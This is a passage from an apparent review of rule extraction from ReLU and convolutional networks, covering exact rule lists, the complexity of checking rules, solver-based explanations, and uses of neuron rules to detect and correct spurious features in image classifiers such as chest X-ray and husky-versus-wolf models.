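A = ReLU(3 red + L − 3) and B = ReLU(red + L − 1).

For a red tomato, both neurons output L, so A + B = 2L. This is 2 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. For a yellow tomato, neither sum can be positive, so A + B = 0. The exact rules are:

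- if red and medium, then ripe;
- if red and big, then ripe;
- otherwise, not ripe.

For larger networks, the algorithm works forward from the input:

1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, add feature values to an antecedent until they settle whether the neuron is active, whatever the other features are. Store the neuron's linear formula with the rule, or zero if the neuron is inactive.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, combine the rules of the neurons that feed it and drop contradictory combinations. Within each remaining combination, the neuron's sum is again a linear formula of the input, so step 1 works here too.
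3. At the output, keep the rules for which the score is positive.

Every rule lists the features in the same order, without gaps. Two rules can then be true together only if one is the beginning of the other, so the algorithm doesn't have to try every combination. However, this format splits simple rules into several narrower ones. If colour comes first, a rule about big tomatoes of any colour becomes one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones.

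Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public datasets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons. The method accepts only categorical inputs, so they divided numerical columns into three ranges. They also made a shorter list for each network by keeping only the rules that at least one training example satisfies. The rule counts in the table cover only the positive class, such as "acceptable". The figures in brackets give fidelity on the test cases that the network got wrong.

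| Prediction | Possible inputs | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Fidelity of the pedagogical tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% (98.2%) | 94.9% (85.5%) |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% (93.3%) | 93.6% (90.4%) |
| Admission to a nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% (53.1%) | 98.4% (87.5%) |
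| Acceptable car | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% (53.8%) | 95.1% (38.5%) |

The exact lists have 100% fidelity on every possible input, but they can be very long. The list for income has 12,802 rules, while listing the 1,793 different positive examples in the training data would take only about a seventh as many entries. Lists for larger networks are likely to be even longer. Nine hidden neurons can form at most 512 patterns of activity, while 100 can form about 10³⁰, though many of these patterns may never occur.

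The nursery results suggest that shortening the lists is unsafe for a reader looking for the network's faults, although Lal and Mithal conclude that it is a safe way to make the lists easier to understand. Leaving out 38 of the 280 rules lowered fidelity only to 98.5% overall, but to 53.1% on the network's errors. The bracketed figures are rough, since the percentages suggest only 32 errors for nurseries and 13 for cars.

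### How hard it is to check a rule

When an exact list is too long, one could extract a short rule by a cheaper method and then check whether it is true for every input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, examines how hard this check is for four kinds of rule:

- A propositional rule uses ranges of single inputs, such as "if the patient is over 60 and the tumour is larger than 2 cm, then relapse".
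- An oblique rule uses weighted sums, such as "if age plus ten times the tumour's size is above 80, then relapse".
- An M-of-N rule requires a certain number of conditions to be true.
- A monotonicity rule describes the effect of a change, such as "a larger tumour never changes the answer from relapse to no relapse".

For ReLU networks, checking any of these is co-NP-complete. "Co-NP" means that if a rule is false, there is a short proof of this that a computer can verify quickly. The proof lists which neurons are active at a counterexample and which of the rule's conditions are true there. The network is linear for that pattern of active neurons, so linear programming can quickly confirm that such an input exists. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. No known method is always fast, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem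 in co-NP.

Wurm covers all four kinds of rule by converting one kind of check into another. A propositional rule is a simple oblique rule, and an oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with a single condition. To check a monotonicity rule, one can place two copies of the network side by side, give one the smaller tumour and the other the larger, and check an oblique rule about the pair.

The proof that the check is hard starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three literals with "or", such as "a or b or not c". Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The first two hidden layers turn each input x into a value for "true", which is positive only when x is above 0.5, and a value for "false", which is positive only when x is below 0.5. For each clause, another neuron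 adds the values of the three literals and caps the sum at 1. The output reaches 1 only if every clause neuron reaches 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when no choice satisfies all the clauses, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve 3SAT. Checking rules is no easier in general for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. This limits the hope of Burkhardt and colleagues that computers could verify formulas too large for people to read.

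These results describe the worst case, so many individual rules may still be quick to check. A rule about one neuron and the layer below it is always easy to check if each input neuron has a known range. One sets every input to the least favourable value that the antecedent allows and adds up the weighted inputs. If the neuron is still active, the rule is true for every combination of inputs. For an M-of-N rule, one assumes that only the M least helpful literals are true. Rules that span several layers can be hard to check because the neurons in a hidden layer can't take every combination of values.

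Wurm also considers whole sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. Checking either property is co-NP-hard for the first three kinds of rule. The check is trivial for monotonicity rules. Any network that always gives the same output obeys all of them, so they are always consistent and never exhaustive.

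No finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can determine every output of a ReLU network exactly, unless the output is constant. Such rules can restrict the output to a range when the input is in some region, but they can't require it to equal, for example, twice the input. Wherever the output varies smoothly, a slight shift in it breaks no rule. The exact lists of *NN2Rules* are consistent with this limit because they give only the class, not the score, for a finite number of possible inputs.

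### Proofs that start from one input

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, prove rules that cover only part of the input space. Their method starts from one input, such as a patient's record, and finds a condition that guarantees the network's answer for every input that satisfies it. Inputs that don't satisfy the condition may have the same class or a different one. The method has four steps:

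1. Write the network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints.
2. Add the constraint that the network's answer is not the class it actually gives this input. This contradicts the input's exact values.
3. Prove the contradiction with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of such constraints can all be true.
4. Use the proof to replace the exact values with a broader condition that still leads to a contradiction. The technique for this is called Craig interpolation.

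Step 3 is slow because every ReLU neuron has two possible states, active and inactive. Kolárik and colleagues speed it up by using the states that the neurons have for the chosen input. They compare three versions:

- "Guide" makes the solver try these states first. It can still consider the others.
- "Fix" allows only these states, and adds them to the explanation as conditions. Kolárik and colleagues prove that the explanation is still correct for the original network.
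- "Hybrid" first finds a slightly altered input that the network puts in a different class. It leaves neurons free if their state differs between the two inputs, and fixes the rest.

Their small example has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden neurons:

A = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and B = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃).

The score for class 1 is A − 4B, and the score for class 2 is its negative. For the input (1, 1, 3), A is 5 and B is 0, so the network outputs class 1. A stays active and B stays inactive when 2x₁ + x₃ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃. Under these conditions, the score for class 1 is 2x₁ + x₃, which is positive, so the network always outputs class 1. This proves the rule "if A is active and B is not, then class 1".

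The condition x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ relates three inputs, which a list of separate ranges can't do. The rule doesn't cover all of class 1, however. For the input (1, 2, 0.5), B is active with a value of 0.5, but A is 2.5, so the score for class 1 is still positive.

Kolárik and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs) and two medical ones (heart-attack risk and obesity). They explained 100 inputs from each. The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer, with up to 14 layers for images and 8 for the medical data. All the networks were fully connected. The researchers expect the method to handle convolutional networks too, but leave those to future work.

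Each explanation had a time limit of 15 minutes for traffic signs, 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5 for the medical data. Without guiding or fixing, the solver never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four layers. "Fix" was generally the fastest version on the medical data and the traffic signs, but ran out of time on some of the deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. "Hybrid" was usually the fastest or second fastest. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods ran out of time.

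They also compared their method with VeriX, an earlier tool that tests the inputs one by one to see which can vary without changing the answer. VeriX was much slower on images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, but slightly faster on the heart-attack data, which have 13.

On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, explanations from "fix" covered everything that those from "guide" covered, even though "fix" adds conditions, which might be expected to make its explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation can find broader conditions when it has fewer cases to consider.

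The explanations that Kolárik and colleagues compute are far too long to read. They can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX's. To make them easier to interpret, Kolárik and colleagues compute an altered image that still satisfies the condition. For an MNIST digit, this image shows pixels that can be darker without changing the network's answer. Computing it takes only a few seconds, but it shows the reader only one example of what the condition allows.

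## What the rules have been used for on images

Researchers have used neuron rules on images mainly to find classifiers that get the right answer for a bad reason, such as the background of a photograph. Most of this work demonstrates how someone can use the rules to find a suspicious literal or change a rule. Researchers have rarely measured whether the rules help people find faults or improve a classifier's performance on new images.

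### Chest X-rays

Ngan and colleagues applied ERIC to classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and COVID-19. They trained VGG16 networks with Elite BackProp and extracted rules of at most three literals from the last convolutional layer. The table gives averages over five networks per condition.

| Condition | Training X-rays | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
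| Pleural effusion | 200 with it, 200 healthy | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 | 200 with it, 200 healthy | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

It isn't clear whether these figures come from the training X-rays or from new ones.

To find concepts that the two tasks share, Ngan and his co-authors mapped where each kernel in the effusion networks usually responds (its fingerprint) and grouped similar fingerprints. Four groups matched regions of the chest: the lungs and their edges, the middle of the chest with the heart, the area where the heart meets the diaphragm, and the diaphragm itself. The remaining 66% matched no clear region. The researchers then assigned the kernels of the COVID-19 networks to the same groups. More of these kernels belonged to the area where the heart meets the diaphragm, and fewer to the middle of the chest.

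The procedure itself produces some of the sharing, because it puts every COVID-19 kernel into one of the groups found for effusion. Kernels in the same group respond in the same place, but not necessarily to the same thing.

Some of the effusion rules make medical sense. One classifies an X-ray as healthy if the edges of the lungs are clear, the heart has a normal shape and there is no haze beside it. The COVID-19 rules were more accurate, but one of their kernels responded to the overall look of the image. Its norm was high for sharp X-rays with a black background and low for greyish ones. The rules classified any X-ray with a high norm as healthy, and a low norm was one of the conditions for classifying an X-ray as COVID-19.

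Greyness is not a symptom of COVID-19, but it could reveal the class through a difference in equipment or image processing, because all the healthy X-rays came from one collection and all the COVID-19 ones from another. Ngan and colleagues knew of this risk when they combined the collections, so the rules confirmed a fault they had reason to expect. Still, the rules identified a particular kernel to investigate, which could not be done from the accuracy of 98.6% alone.

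However, the network may not depend on that kernel. It belongs to the group with no clear region, and switching off that group hardly changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. Other kernels may also detect the difference between the collections, or the networks may classify nearly as accurately using only the lungs. Testing them on healthy and COVID-19 X-rays from a single hospital would help settle this, but Ngan and colleagues didn't do this test.

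### A doctor edits the rules

*Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on pleural effusion, presents an interface that lets a doctor swap the kernels in a rule set and see the effect. An experienced medical professional replaced three of the five kernels in one set with two for the hilar regions, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. Of the three removed, two responded around a collarbone, which should have nothing to do with effusion, and one had no clear region.

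The edited rules were slightly less faithful to the network, as the previous section described, but no less accurate. Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that accuracy on the 80 validation X-rays rose from 92.5% to 93.8%, a difference of one X-ray.

The choice of relevant regions is also open to question. The 2023 study counts the costophrenic angles, the lower outer corners of the lungs, among the less relevant regions, although the first X-ray study notes that effusion often blunts them. With only the kernels for the corners and collarbones left on, the network was 54.8% accurate, little better than guessing. This may be because the program that located the regions was less reliable for the corners, so some kernels may be mislabeled.

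Editing the rules leaves the original network unchanged. The 2024 study therefore trained a smaller network, with 14.7 million parameters instead of 33.6 million and an added layer of four kernels. One version was trained to copy the original network's answers, and another to copy both those answers and the activation grids of the four kernels in the edited rules. Both were 94.0% accurate on the training X-rays. On the validation X-rays, the first was 87.5% accurate and the second 92.5%, the same as the original network.

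This is the clearest measured benefit in the X-ray work, though it amounts to four X-rays out of 80. It suggests that copying useful kernels helps a small network, but it doesn't show that medical relevance makes them useful, because no version copied four equally predictive but medically irrelevant kernels.

### Turning an unwanted concept into a training penalty

Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use NeSyFOLD's rules to decide how to retrain the network. In their main example, a network distinguishes desert roads from streets, and one of its rules predicts "desert road" from a kernel for sky. A user might object that streets have sky above them too. The method, called NeSyBiCor, then works as follows:

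1. For each class, the user lists unwanted concepts, such as sky and buildings for desert roads, and wanted ones, such as ground and sand.
2. For each kernel in the rules that has "sky" in its name and counts in favour of the class, take the ten training images that activate it most. Write each activation grid as a list of numbers, and average the ten lists.
3. Average the results over all the sky kernels. This gives one list, the concept vector for sky. Do the same for the other concepts.
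4. Retrain the network with a penalty added to the classification error. The penalty rises when a kernel's grid resembles the vector of an unwanted concept and falls when it resembles that of a wanted one.
5. Every five epochs, extract new rules and update the vectors, in case other kernels have started to respond to sky.

For one kernel on one image, the penalty is

0.05 × (sum of similarities to unwanted concepts) − 0.001 × (sum of similarities to wanted concepts),

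and the total adds this up over all kernels and images. Similarity here is cosine similarity, as in the method for grouping kernels. Suppose a grid has only four positions, two at the top of the picture and two at the bottom. The vector for sky is 4, 4, 0, 0 and the vector for ground is 0, 0, 4, 4. A kernel with the grid 0, 0, 2, 2 has a similarity of 1 to ground and 0 to sky, so it lowers the penalty by 0.001. A kernel with the grid 3, 3, 0, 0 raises it by 0.05.

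The second kernel might respond to treetops. The vectors record where a kernel is active, not what it responds to, so the method penalises anything that tends to appear where the sky does. Halving the kernel's activations would also not change the penalty.

The formula also uses one list of unwanted concepts for all images, although the user's lists differ by class. For example, trees are wanted for forest roads but unwanted for streets. If the program follows the formula literally, it pushes the same kernels in both directions.

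Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six sets of photographs from Places365, with 50 epochs of retraining. The last column gives the share of training images that the rules classified using an unwanted concept. In each cell, the first figure is from before retraining and the second is from after.

| Images | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Literals | Unwanted concept used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
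| Bathroom, bedroom | 92%, 93% | 92%, 88% | 23, 6 | 11%, 0% |
| Desert road, street | 97%, 97% | 97%, 96% | 10, 4 | 46%, 0% |
| Desert road, highway | 86%, 86% | 91%, 77% | 27, 6 | 46%, 36% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86%, 78% | 87%, 74% | 41, 11 | 66%, 47% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91%, 93% | 93%, 86% | 23, 9 | 36%, 1% |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79%, 74% | 82%, 78% | 51, 24 | 67%, 29% |

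On three of the sets, unwanted concepts almost disappeared from the decisions and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In the new rules for desert roads and streets, the only kernel that counts in favour of "desert road" responds to patches of ground and road. On the other three sets, many decisions still relied on unwanted concepts, and accuracy fell by 5 points on one set and 8 on another. Padalkar and colleagues expect the method to become harder to use as the number of classes grows. They also warn against forbidding something essential, such as beds in bedrooms.

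The fall in fidelity is a more serious problem than the modest fall in accuracy. After retraining, the rules for desert roads and highways give a different answer from the network on 23% of images, even though there are only two classes. A sky kernel that has dropped out of the rules may still influence the network's answer through the dense layers. The results show that the rules use sky less, but they don't show that the network uses it less. This objection doesn't apply if the rules replace the dense layers, as NeSyFOLD allows.

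Padalkar and colleagues also suggest that the corrected rules may do better on photographs from other sources, but they didn't test this. The known benefits are that the rules match the user's wishes more closely and are about a third as long.

### Rules over parts of birds

ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares patches of a new picture with prototypes, which are patches it learned in training. It can explain a single answer by showing the prototypes that influenced that answer most. Parise and Mac Namee (2025) sought rules for the classifier as a whole in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*.

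Each prototype gets a score for each picture, based on its best match anywhere in the picture, and the score is converted to "present" or "absent". An adapted version of RIPPER, a standard rule learner, then learns rules for one class at a time. It adds conditions that separate the class from the others, then deletes those that don't help on held-out pictures. One resulting rule predicts a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78, which show patterns of plumage, are present and prototype 22, which also shows a plumage pattern, is absent.

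Binarisation adds random noise to each score before comparing it with a threshold, which is unusual. If Parise and Mac Namee keep the noise when they extract rules, the same picture can give different literals on different runs, and a prototype with a score of 0 would count as present 63% of the time.

With ten kinds of bird, the method produced 71 rules from about 196 pictures, or fewer than three pictures per rule. The rules were 71.6% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the network, and matched its predictions on 70.4% of test pictures. Parise and Mac Namee present the rules as a debugging aid, but they don't report any fault the rules exposed. With so many mismatches, a strange rule could easily be a mistake by the rule learner rather than the network.

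### Patterns that point to odd photographs

POEM, a tool by Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022), looks for patterns that link objects in an image to the network's answer, such as "if bed, then bedroom". It names each kernel in the last convolutional layer after an object, much as NeSyFOLD does, but is stricter about when an image counts as having that object. For a bed to count, a separate program must find one in the photograph, the bed kernel must be strongly active, and the bed must cover at least half of the strongly active area. This rules out some cases in which the bed kernel is active because of something else. Three rule learners then search for the patterns.

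Dadvar and colleagues tried POEM on a network that distinguishes bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with 92.4% accuracy. A pattern linking beds to bedrooms applied to 19% of the photographs, and the network classified 99% of those as bedrooms. A pattern linking tiles to kitchens was less reliable, as the network classified the photograph as a different room in 14% of cases.

A user can click on a pattern to see its exceptions. For tiles, these might be bedrooms with tiled floors, photographs with the wrong label, or rooms that are hard to recognise. For beds, the most interesting photographs are those that the network classifies as bedrooms but the dataset labels as something else. If POEM ran on all 15,000 photographs of these rooms, only about 30 would be of this kind, few enough to check by hand.

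That is a practical way to look for labelling errors, but Dadvar and colleagues don't say whether they found any. They conclude that the network mostly uses the right concepts. However, their checks show only that a bed kernel responds to beds, not that the network's answer depends on that kernel.

### From "snow, so wolf" to a better classifier

The best-known example of a classifier that relies on the background comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). The researchers built in the fault on purpose, though people often retell it as an accident. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

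In one study, 27 people saw ten of a classifier's answers, including one husky in snow that it called a wolf. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. After seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced the answers, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The measured benefit came from highlighted pictures, not rules.

Neuron rules could expose the same fault. For example, a network that distinguishes wolves from huskies might yield the rule "if kernel 31 is active, then wolf", with the kernel named "snow". This rule would be suspicious because huskies also live in snow. A researcher would first check the name by running the network on pictures of pale sand and white floors. If these also activate the kernel, it responds to light backgrounds in general.

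The next check needs photographs that separate the animal from the snow. Suppose the test set has 200 photographs and the rules amount to "wolf if there is snow, husky if not":

| Photographs | Number | Correct answers from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 90 | 90 |
| Wolves without snow | 10 | 0 |
| Huskies in snow | 10 | 0 |
| Huskies without snow | 90 | 90 |

The rules are 90% accurate overall but wrong on all 20 photographs where the animal and the background don't match. The network needs separate testing on these 20, because high overall agreement with the rules doesn't show that it makes the same mistakes. For example, if the network agrees with the rules on 95% of the 200 photographs, the ten disagreements could all be wolves without snow that the network recognises correctly.

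If 20 photographs are too few for a test, one can alter others. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes one on a network that seemed to use people in the background to distinguish Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Pasting a person into 60 photographs that the network had classified as huskies lowered the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265. A blank patch seems to have lowered it only to 0.342, so most of the drop came from the person and not from covering part of the picture. For wolves, one could replace the snow with grass.

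There are several ways to correct the fault:

- Delete the snow literal and learn the rules again without kernel 31. This works only if the rules are the classifier in use and other kernels can distinguish the animals.
- Balance the training photographs. If 2,000 of them have the same proportions as the test set, keeping equal numbers of all four kinds leaves only 400. With the 20 photographs of Ribeiro and colleagues it is impossible, because removing the snow would remove every wolf. New photographs are then the only solution.
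- Retrain with a penalty, as NeSyBiCor does. But snow usually lies at the bottom of a picture, where the animal's legs are, so the penalty could also discourage kernels that respond to the animal.

Whichever method is used, the classifier has to be tested again on the 20 mismatched photographs or, preferably, on new ones of the same kinds. It is not enough that the new rules omit the word "snow", since another kernel may now respond to snow instead.

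Such corrections may only partly succeed. *S²COPE* (2026) reports one for skin photographs, in which coloured stickers appear beside harmless lesions. The method, which describes concepts in words instead of extracting rules, identified the stickers without being told about them, filtered out photographs that contained them and retrained the classifier. Adding a sticker to a photograph of a malignant lesion that the classifier had recognised made it give the wrong answer 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards. The filter missed about one in six of the photographs with stickers, which may partly explain the remaining errors.

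### Missing comparisons and tests

The obvious alternative to rules is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. Ngan and colleagues call their explanations more useful than heat maps, but neither they nor the studies of NeSyBiCor, ProtoPNet rules or POEM compared the two. The greyness of an X-ray would be a good test case, because it has no particular location for a heat map to highlight. Snow does have a location, so a heat map might reveal it as quickly as a rule would.

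Tests with practitioners are almost as rare, and the review of the X-ray rules is the only one these studies report. Padalkar and colleagues themselves chose the unwanted concepts, and Parise and Mac Namee leave user studies to future work.

*VisionLogic* (2025) comes closest to such a test. The method turns neurons into true-or-false statements and finds the parts of pictures that those statements refer to. Participants studied a classifier's answers with these explanations, then predicted its answers on new pictures without the explanations. On the husky and wolf task, which aimed to detect a bias, participants who had studied VisionLogic's explanations did significantly better than those in every other condition. The participants studied pictures rather than written rules, and were not specialists checking a system they use at work.

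All of these classifiers have few classes. The X-ray classifiers have two, NeSyBiCor's have two or three, POEM's has three and the bird classifier has ten. People would most need help finding faults in a classifier with hundreds of classes, but its rules are also likely to be the least faithful, so a user who acted on a suspicious rule might be correcting something the network doesn't do.
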